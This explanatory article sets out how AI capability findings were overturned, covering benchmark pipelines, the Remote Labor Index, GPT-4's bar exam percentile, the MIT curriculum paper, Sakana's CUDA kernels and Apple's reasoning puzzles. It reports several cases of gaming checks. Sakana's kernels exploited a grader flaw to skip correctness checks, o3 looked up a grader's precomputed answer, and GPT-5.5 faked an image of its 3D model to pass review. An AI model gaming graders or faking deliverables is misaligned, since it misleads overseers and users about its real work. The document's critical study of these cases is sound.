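# How Findings About AI Capabilities Get Overturned

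## What an AI evaluation measures and what it means to overturn one

An AI evaluation is a test or study meant to show what an AI system can do. It may be a set of exam questions, a long task that a model works on by itself with ordinary software, or a trial in which people do their work with and without AI. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models. Companies publish tables of benchmark scores when they announce new models, and journalists, investors and governments use these scores to judge how much AI has advanced.

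Between 2023 and 2026, researchers re-examined the methods behind several widely quoted findings and discovered faults that reversed or greatly narrowed them. Some of these findings were sceptical, meaning that people read them as showing that AI could not do something, or did it worse than believed. Others were bullish, meaning that people read them as showing that AI could do something, or did it better than believed. To overturn a finding is to withdraw it, reverse it or narrow it substantially because of a fault in the method or in how the result was read.

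### From a task to a headline

Every claim about what AI can do depends on a series of choices. Researchers choose the tasks and the elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget they use to bring out a model's best performance. They use a grader (a program, an answer key, another model or a person) to judge whether each answer is correct. They then turn the results into a score, compare it with human performance, and summarize the finding in a sentence that others repeat.

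In this invented example, a research group wants to know whether a model can do a bookkeeper's work. It collects 100 small ledgers, each with one error, and asks the model to find and fix the error. On a sound test, the model would score 60 out of 100. Each cell below changes one thing and leaves the rest sound.

| Link | Fault that makes the model look weaker | Fault that makes the model look stronger |
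|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten ledgers lack the page with the error on it, and the model would have fixed six of them: 54 | The solutions to 20 ledgers were in the training data, so the model gets all 20 right instead of 12: 68 |
| Elicitation | The model has no spreadsheet program and slips in its sums: 45 | The model gets ten tries at each ledger, and one success is enough: 80 |
| Grader | The answer key is wrong for five ledgers that the model fixed: 55 | A marking program checks only that the columns balance, and the model forces 15 more to balance with made-up entries: 75 |
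| Score | The testers' server loses eight correct answers, and they count these as failures: 52 | The testers drop the ten longest ledgers, all of which the model failed: 60 of 90, or 67% |
| Comparison | Experts with an hour per ledger score 85 | Students with ten minutes per ledger score 40 |
| Headline | "AI cannot keep books" | "AI can replace bookkeepers" |

In the last two rows, the score stays at 60 and only readers' interpretation of it changes. Faults can also cancel each other out. A test with both the missing pages and the leaked solutions would produce a score close to 60, so a plausible score is poor evidence that the test was sound.

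The Remote Labor Index is a real benchmark with the same links. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI built it to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete from start to finish. An agent is a model set up to carry out a job with tools, without step-by-step direction. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

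Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private to guard against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include tests that have been public for a while. If it does, the score partly measures memory. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 got 65% on fixed, public physics questions and 26% on freshly generated ones. The fresh questions may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Fodor adds that a model can improve by training on similar problems without having seen the exact answers, and keeping a test private does less to prevent that.

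A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that AI systems saturate new benchmarks year after year while their economic effect seems to grow more slowly. A saturated benchmark can make progress appear to have stopped. The Remote Labor Index had the opposite problem in 2025, when every agent failed nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added an Elo rating, a relative measure also used in chess, based on graders' comparisons of two agents' work on the same project. With the professionals' work fixed at 1,000, the agents rated between 411 and 509, revealing differences that barely showed in the pass rate.

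The effect of elicitation is easy to overstate when the numbers are small. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed four of 240 projects (1.7%) when it worked through a command line and two (0.8%) when it operated a graphical desktop. The command-line score was about twice as high, but the difference was only two projects.

Grading such work is slow. Three people compare each deliverable with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, though high agreement is easy to reach when almost all the work deserves to fail. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described an attempt to replace the graders with an AI judge. Researchers tuned the judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human one, then tried it on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's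 work, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so its scores would have supported a claim that the new models beat the old ones, but not that AI could do almost a fifth of the work.

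The way passes and failures are turned into a percentage can change an evaluation's result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some questions in sensitive fields, so evaluators had to decide how to score blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18%, or 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026). Counting them as failures moved the model from second place to 94th. The lower figure may be fair to a user who wants an answer, but it scores blocked questions as if the model didn't know the answers.

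Missing results pose a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first reported the same model's Remote Labor Index score as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The Center had calculated that the model would still score 14.6% if it failed all 22 missing projects. The current score is 15.8%, slightly below the first figure but above that minimum.

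Chance also affects a score, because any set of tasks is a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated so that if researchers repeated the test many times with new tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true success rate. For 60 ledgers out of 100, the range is roughly 50% to 70%. With 400 ledgers and the same success rate, it shrinks to about 55% to 65%. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards for professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads one table with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. The ranges mostly overlap, so the two scores alone do not establish which model is better. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for errors in the test itself, such as a wrong answer key.

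The human side of the comparison needs as much care as the AI side. The Remote Labor Index compares AI work with one finished piece of work per project, produced by freelancers who had logged an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. A second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first, so a typical professional would score below 100%.

A headline can then go beyond what was measured. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, so a pass rate on these projects is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Claims about general abilities go even further beyond the results. Angelina Wang, a co-organiser of the workshop behind Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), holds that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well "but not underlying traits and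 capabilities". When the organisers asked participants how far they agreed with statements about AI, there was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for a machine. A headline that AI can or cannot reason therefore depends on a definition of reasoning as well as on the score.

### Wrong, over-read and superseded

People say that a finding "didn't hold up" in three quite different situations, and the ledgers can illustrate each.

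A finding may be overturned because the measurement was wrong. For example, if a research group finds five mistakes in its answer key, and regrading the model's original answers raises the score from 55 to 60, the 55 should no longer be quoted.

Sometimes the measurement was correct but people concluded too much from it, so overturning the finding means keeping the number and narrowing the claim. For example, a model may fix 60 out of 100 ledgers, but if nobody tested whether it could get a missing receipt from a client, the result doesn't show that AI can replace bookkeepers.

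A finding can also be true but superseded by newer models. If a model released a year later fixes 90 ledgers, 60 is still the correct score for the older model, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a description of current AI.

These cases can be told apart by asking what would happen if the suspected fault were repaired and the original model retested. If the score would change materially, the measurement was wrong. If the score would hold but still not support the published claim, the claim was an over-reading. If only a newer model would produce a different result, the finding has been superseded rather than overturned. Forecasters lose a piece of evidence when a measurement proves wrong but gain one when a finding is superseded, because the old and new scores together show how fast the technology is moving.

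The first Remote Labor Index finding has been superseded. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents on the index's projects, and the best, Manus, completed 2.5% of them. They concluded that AI systems were far from able to do remote work on their own. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* called the outcome "damning". The best score has since risen to 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page about the model it announced on 9 November 2026.

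| Results published | Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
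| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The rise is too large to be explained by chance. With 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for a rate of 2.5%, and about 35% to 48% for a rate of 41.3%.

Elicitation improved along with the models, however, so better models may not explain all of the rise in scores. For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. In the 2025 tests, graders had found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%, and a critic of this kind might well have caught such failures. So 2.5% probably understated what the 2025 models could have done with better support, though the published scores don't show by how much. Most of the rise still seems to come from better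 models. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 6.3% and 15.8% with much the same kind of setup, although Fable 5, which costs more to use, had a budget of $150 per project against $50 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's own table lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and its successor at more than twice that.

The new figure is as easy to over-interpret as the old one was. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round of 11 tasks, the leading models had satisfied about two-thirds of the grading criteria. A model can earn that much partial credit and still rarely produce finished, usable work. Mazeika and colleagues gave up detailed checklists partly because a design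 could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

### Evaluations in safety decisions

Major AI companies have safety frameworks, written policies that tie precautions to dangerous abilities such as skilled hacking or help with biological weapons. Evaluations are used to determine whether a model has such an ability. Anthropic used a suite of internal tests to judge that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were its strongest models yet at cyber tasks, according to their system card (the safety document released with a model). In the same document, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. A score that is too low can lead a company to release a model without the protections it needs. A score that is too high can keep a model from people who would benefit from it, and repeated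 false alarms make the next warning easier to ignore. Weak elicitation is a particular worry because an attacker may spend far longer than the testers did on getting a model to perform.

Public forecasts use the same material. Mazeika and colleagues offer their index as a basis for forecasting effects on the labour market, and a forecaster who took 2.5% as a lasting limit would have been badly wrong within 13 months. Outsiders often cannot tell how good this material is. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported the results of Epoch's latest reviews of eight benchmarks. The reviewers verified one, judged three flawed, and did not have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.

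## GPT-4's exam scores and Sakana's code speedups

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Three months later, a paper reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from mathematics and computer science courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said made AI software run 10 to 100 times faster. All three findings spread quickly, and each had a different fault. OpenAI's percentile compared GPT-4 with an unsuitable group of people, the MIT test procedure led the model to the answers, and the code being graded could exploit flaws in Sakana's grader.

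### The bar exam

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test scored out of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical exercises, such as drafting a legal memo. A score of 270 is enough to pass in most of these states. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind OpenAI's claim. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68% for human candidates. Its total score was 297, while OpenAI reported 298.

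The "top 10%" figure depended on other people's scores as well as GPT-4's. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the percentile and that the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez found a possible source in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, which stopped publishing them in 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart for February 2019 but only at the 70th on the one for July 2018.

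The charts differ because most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. The median score is about 264 on the February chart, which is below the usual pass mark, and 282 on the July chart.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are also retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers alone. No one publishes the full distribution of their scores, so he assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate with the formula σ = (x − μ) / z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the failure rate. On this curve, GPT-4 scored higher than about 62% of first-time takers.

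To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, which excluded about 31% of first-time test-takers. Of every 69 who remained, about 31 scored lower than GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile. Martínez's tables give the 45th percentile, but his abstract gives the 48th. He changed his method between drafts, so the 48th may come from an earlier one.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
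|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, and the right row depends on the claim being made. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* (2024) quotes Martínez telling a legal education course that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the percentile was meant to compare GPT-4 with a lawyer. OpenAI wrote "test takers", so the fairest correction of its sentence is probably the 62nd or 68th percentile. The 45th percentile is for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and even then it is a loose measure of legal skill, because candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark.

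The 15th percentile for writing is the least reliable figure in the table. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam, but a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 scored 140 on the written half, so this rule removed most of the people who scored lower than GPT-4, including some who passed the exam. Martínez concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. The true percentile for writing is probably still somewhat higher.

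Martínez also doubted the written score. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed point sheet for each question, and first mark 30 sample essays blind to align their standards. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked GPT-4's answers by discussing them and comparing them with answers that state bars publish as good examples, whose scores are not public. They had also given GPT-4 each essay question one part at a time, which produced more detailed answers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not copy the official process, but say they tried to mark conservatively and that other colleagues who saw samples gave marks at least as high.

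Small marking errors would change the percentile considerably. If GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, it would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers. OpenAI's own results gave some reason to suspect generous marking, because they put GPT-4 between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for school students.

Martínez ran the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. When he varied the prompt, GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and fuller instructions. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles for this half of the exam. The choice of prompt therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of comparison group, and better prompting would have raised GPT-4's rank.

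Martínez dated his first version 8 May 2023 and posted it on 18 May, about two months after OpenAI's announcement. Many readers learned of the correction only when the journal version came out in March 2024, a year after the claim. The closest thing to a reply is the final paper by Katz and colleagues, published that April. They list Martínez's paper in their references and argue in the main text that GPT-4 passed, but they don't repeat the overall percentile there. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed, because only very large errors in the essay marks could erase its 28-point margin. He also still finds a large improvement over GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. He estimates that GPT-3.5 ranked at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, about 60 percentile points below GPT-4.

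### The MIT curriculum

In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected problem sets, exams and other coursework from 30 MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They counted each part of a question separately, for a total of 4,550 items. They then drew a random test set of 288, excluding questions that used images or lacked a written solution. GPT-4 scored 90% with no help and 100% by the end of the procedure.

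The procedure had several rounds. GPT-4 first answered every question unaided. A second copy of GPT-4 then compared each answer with the official solution and gave it a mark from 0 to 5. Any question that fell short of full marks went on to the next round, where the model tried again with a different kind of help:

- Worked examples, consisting of the three most similar questions in the collection and their solutions, raised the score to 93%.
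- Prompts to reason step by step raised it to 95%.
- Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer raised it to 97%.
- Asking it to answer as various named experts in the field settled the last eight or nine questions.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they passed questions along this chain "until achieving a perfect score", so a score of 100% mainly shows that they continued until every answer was marked correct.

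Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, three MIT students about to enter their final year, saw the paper on the morning of 16 June 2023, the day after it went online. They recount in *What follows is a critical analysis* (2023) that they doubted the method within an hour and the dataset within two. They published their critique the next day.

The students found ten questions that nobody could solve from the information given, according to Wccftech (2023). If all ten were in the 288-question test set, the highest honest score was 278, or 96.5%. A perfect score therefore suggested that the model had seen the solutions or that the marking was wrong.

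The students found that the worked examples were leaking solutions into the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had split 1,679 questions into 4,550 parts, and a program chose the most similar items as examples. The closest match to one part of a problem may well be another part of the same problem, or a near copy of it from another exam. Its solution can then contain the answer the model is supposed to find.

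The third fault was using the official solutions to decide which questions GPT-4 could try again. A student who guesses on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right. If someone with the answer key allows up to five independent guesses and stops the student at the first correct one, the chance rises to 76%. Marking errors also tended to inflate the score, because the model got another try when the grader wrongly rejected a good answer, while a question with a wrongly accepted answer counted as solved and was not tried again.

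Some of this help is defensible. Drori (2023), in slides for a talk four months before he posted the paper, argued that models should get at least the learning methods that people have, including worked examples and repeated attempts. Students study past problems and revise their work, and a model that decides for itself when to revise shows a real ability. But in an exam, nobody with the answer key tells students which answers to redo.

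The students, helped by volunteers with PhD-level expertise, also began to re-mark GPT-4's first, unaided attempts. They judged about 58% of the first 96 questions correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest invalid or mostly correct. The marking was unfinished and the students had not double-checked it. Chance alone could hardly explain the gap from the published 90%, since the 95% confidence interval for 58% of 96 questions runs from about 48% to 68%.

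The unaided attempts had no worked examples and no second tries, so neither of those faults can explain the gap of roughly 30 points. The most likely cause is that GPT-4 marked its own answers too leniently. The students had also found an error in the code for unaided attempts that swapped parts of the prompt and produced confused answers. If many of the original answers were confused and 90% still got full marks, GPT-4's grading seems even less reliable.

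On 24 June, nine days after the paper appeared, three of its authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, publicly disowned it. They said Iddo Drori had posted it "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. Their statement ended with the line "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." Wccftech also reports that the paper used MIT's course material without authorisation.

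This leaves a rough estimate that GPT-4 could solve about 60% of text-only MIT coursework questions at the first attempt, which was strong for early 2023 but a third lower than the published figure. Newer models have since come much closer to the original headline claim. A later MIT report found that AI can now credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*. The 2023 paper still doesn't support that finding, because its method would have given a much weaker model a perfect score too.

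### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels, small programs that carry out one step of an AI model's arithmetic on a graphics chip. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but writing them by hand takes rare skill. The AI CUDA Engineer translated ordinary AI code, written in the common toolkit PyTorch, into kernels, then produced many variations and built on the ones that scored best. Sakana claimed that the results ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, as the hardware site Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

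A grader for this task has to check that a new kernel gives the same output as the original code and time how long it takes to run. Sakana later acknowledged that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the grading code that let some kernels avoid the output check. A kernel that avoids the check can skip the calculation and finish almost at once, so the timer records an enormous speedup.

The search method made this fault much more damaging than an ordinary bug. If one kernel in a thousand slipped past the check, it would barely affect the average of a random sample. But Sakana's system kept the fastest candidates and produced more like them, so a fake kernel with an impossibly short run time would beat every genuine one. The largest speedups were therefore the results most likely to be false. Later models found similar tricks on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*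 (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 answering a kernel task with code that looked up the correct answer the grader had already computed.

Users of the social network X found the problem within days by examining and running Sakana's kernels. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025). Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code.

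Sakana conceded the fault in the same week. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces part of its statement, in which the company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper. The company also disclosed that, besides the memory fault, the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* (2025) summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha said preliminary results suggested that the real gains would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

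The two pairs of numbers describe very different speedups, though they look alike. A job that takes 100 minutes would take between one and ten minutes at the speeds Sakana first claimed. If it ran 10% to 100% faster, it would take between 50 and 91 minutes. Those savings would still be valuable to a company that spends heavily on computing, but Ha's figures were preliminary and came from the company whose first measurements had just proved wrong.

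Some of the kernels were genuine. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, considered some of the results impressive and noted that models trained to reason at length could solve the hardest tasks in the set. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studies how often this kind of optimisation goes wrong, using thousands of attempts by AI agents to speed up kernels and other algorithms. The researchers keep a set of real tasks hidden from the agents to check whether a better score reflects better code.

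## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. They reported that leading models could solve small logic puzzles but failed completely on larger versions of the same puzzles, and suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, went further in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, where he wrote that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that fail at a children's puzzle with eight disks.

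Critics replied within days. They were right that some of the puzzles had no solution, and Apple dropped those from a revised version. Most of the other measurements held up, but later work supports a narrower reading of them, which is that models make occasional mistakes and so are more likely to make at least one when they have to list many moves.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on a 2025 school competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better, which suggested that the older questions had leaked into training data. A puzzle comes with all its rules, and researchers can make it harder by adding pieces.

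| Puzzle | Goal | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a single row | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
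| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a set pattern | Roughly proportional to N | Varied widely by model |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without reasoning. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, with its V3. They also ran some of the tests on OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and none of the models could run code. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A program played through every answer and marked it wrong if any move broke the rules or the pieces ended up in the wrong place.

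On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, even when the ordinary models could make extra attempts until they had used as many tokens. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

The reasoning models also wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. According to The Decoder, a German AI news site, METR researcher Lawrence Chan thought it might show good judgment, since a model may recognise that writing out thousands of moves by hand is likely to fail and look for another way. The token counts fit both explanations.

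Some of the evidence about the models' written reasoning is also weak. On easy puzzles, models often found the right answer early and then kept going, which researchers call overthinking. In one example from Shojaee and colleagues, Claude solves a two-disk tower and then repeats the solution six times. But Claude also quotes the goal with the larger disk missing and says there seems to be a typo, so a garbled prompt may explain some of the repetition.

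### Crossings with no solution

The clearest fault was in the River Crossing puzzle. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle can't be solved with a three-person boat and six or more pairs. Apple's grader had counted every answer to these unsolvable versions as a failure.

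Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger river-crossing puzzles from their revised paper. They explain that from six pairs upwards the best boat has four seats, which changes the structure of the puzzle. This explanation understates the problem, because the removed puzzles were impossible to solve as set. The correction changes little for the models they tested, though, because accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists. Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth of the 11 crossings in that puzzle. Lawsen overstated his criticism when he wrote that models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", because he gave no example of a model recognising one.

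Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used only solvable crossings. A two-seat boat can take up to three pairs across, a three-seat boat up to five, and a boat with four or more seats any number. Gemini had little trouble with the three-pair crossing on which the models Apple tested had collapsed, but it struggled with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat. So the failure at three pairs was real, but a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

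Dellibarda Varela and colleagues were more impressed that Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. This puzzle is much easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings. Actors never leave their own agents, so no crossing can break the safety rule. The replication also has a mistake of its own, because its discussion treats crossings with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat as solvable and relatively easy, although the same paper gives the rule that makes them impossible.

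Lawsen also objected to the wording of the Blocks World prompt. The prompt he quotes asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the grader accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions might have wasted effort looking for the shortest one. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum", but nobody has measured how much the wording affected the results.

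### Room for the answer

A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk. Eight disks need 255 moves, 12 need 4,095 and 15 need 32,767. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so a solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. By that estimate, Claude and the DeepSeek models, which had a limit of 64,000 tokens, could not have listed a solution for 13 disks or more. Shojaee and colleagues originally tested towers of 13 or more disks but have since removed everything above 12.

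However, the token limit cannot explain the collapse at seven to nine disks. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the length objection clever and partly true, but noted that the models had failed with eight disks, where the answer was well within the limit. The position of the first error supports him. On eight-disk towers, models typically made an illegal move after 40 or 50 moves, less than a fifth of the way through. A model that runs out of space leaves its list unfinished, but the moves it has already written can all be correct.

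Lawsen's first version had seemed to explain the collapse almost perfectly. He assumed that a model would rewrite the full list of moves at every step, so the token count grew with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, a 64,000-token limit would stop a model at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way. In the second version, Lawsen drops the assumption and acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. He still blames length, because models sometimes stop early to keep an answer short. In one answer that an X user collected, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Apple's test would count such answers as failures, but they don't explain the illegal moves.

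Claude Opus wrote most of the rebuttal, and Lawsen contributed the main idea and ran the experiments. Lawsen intended it as "obvious satire", according to a post of his reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*, but it spread widely as a serious refutation. Besides the mistaken assumption about working, the first version gave one figure for tokens per move and used another in its formulas. Even the corrected version lists the Apple paper under the identification number of DeepSeek's report on R1.

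Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke". That was fair to much of it, including its false explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results, but its claim about impossible crossings was correct. Readers who rejected the whole rebuttal because of its origin would have missed a real fault in Apple's test.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each new request, so no single answer was long. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth legally. These results, from ten attempts per size, count strongly against output length as the main cause. They don't rule out that small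 mistakes accumulated, because one wrong move still ended the attempt.

### Writing a program instead

Another objection was that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short function that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, though he had too little money to run many trials. Chan similarly asked why anyone should judge a language model on its own when ordinary chatbots already come with tools for running code.

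Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so writing one would reveal little about reasoning. They compare their test to an exam where students must integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly. Marcus makes the same comparison and adds that solving the puzzles with code supports his long-held view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

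The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a correct program is weak evidence that a model could work out an unfamiliar puzzle. But an incorrect list of 255 moves is also weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the method. A person who understands long multiplication may still make a slip in a very long calculation. Apple's ban on code was reasonable for a claim about models working without tools, but it makes the results weaker evidence of what AI systems can do in practice, because many of them can run code.

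One of Apple's own experiments helps separate finding a method from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised them, because following a method should be easier than finding one. The natural explanation is that the models already knew the method but failed to carry it out.

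The matching experiment for Checker Jumping is less informative. The algorithm tells the model to try every possible move and backtrack whenever it gets stuck. A computer can do this quickly, but the model has to work through a long search itself. Shojaee and colleagues say the task requires only execution, which is true of the Tower of Hanoi but not of this puzzle.

### One wrong move in 255

Apple's grader gave no credit for a nearly correct solution, so a model with a very small error rate per move could still get a very low score. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution for N disks is p raised to the power 2^N − 1.

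| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
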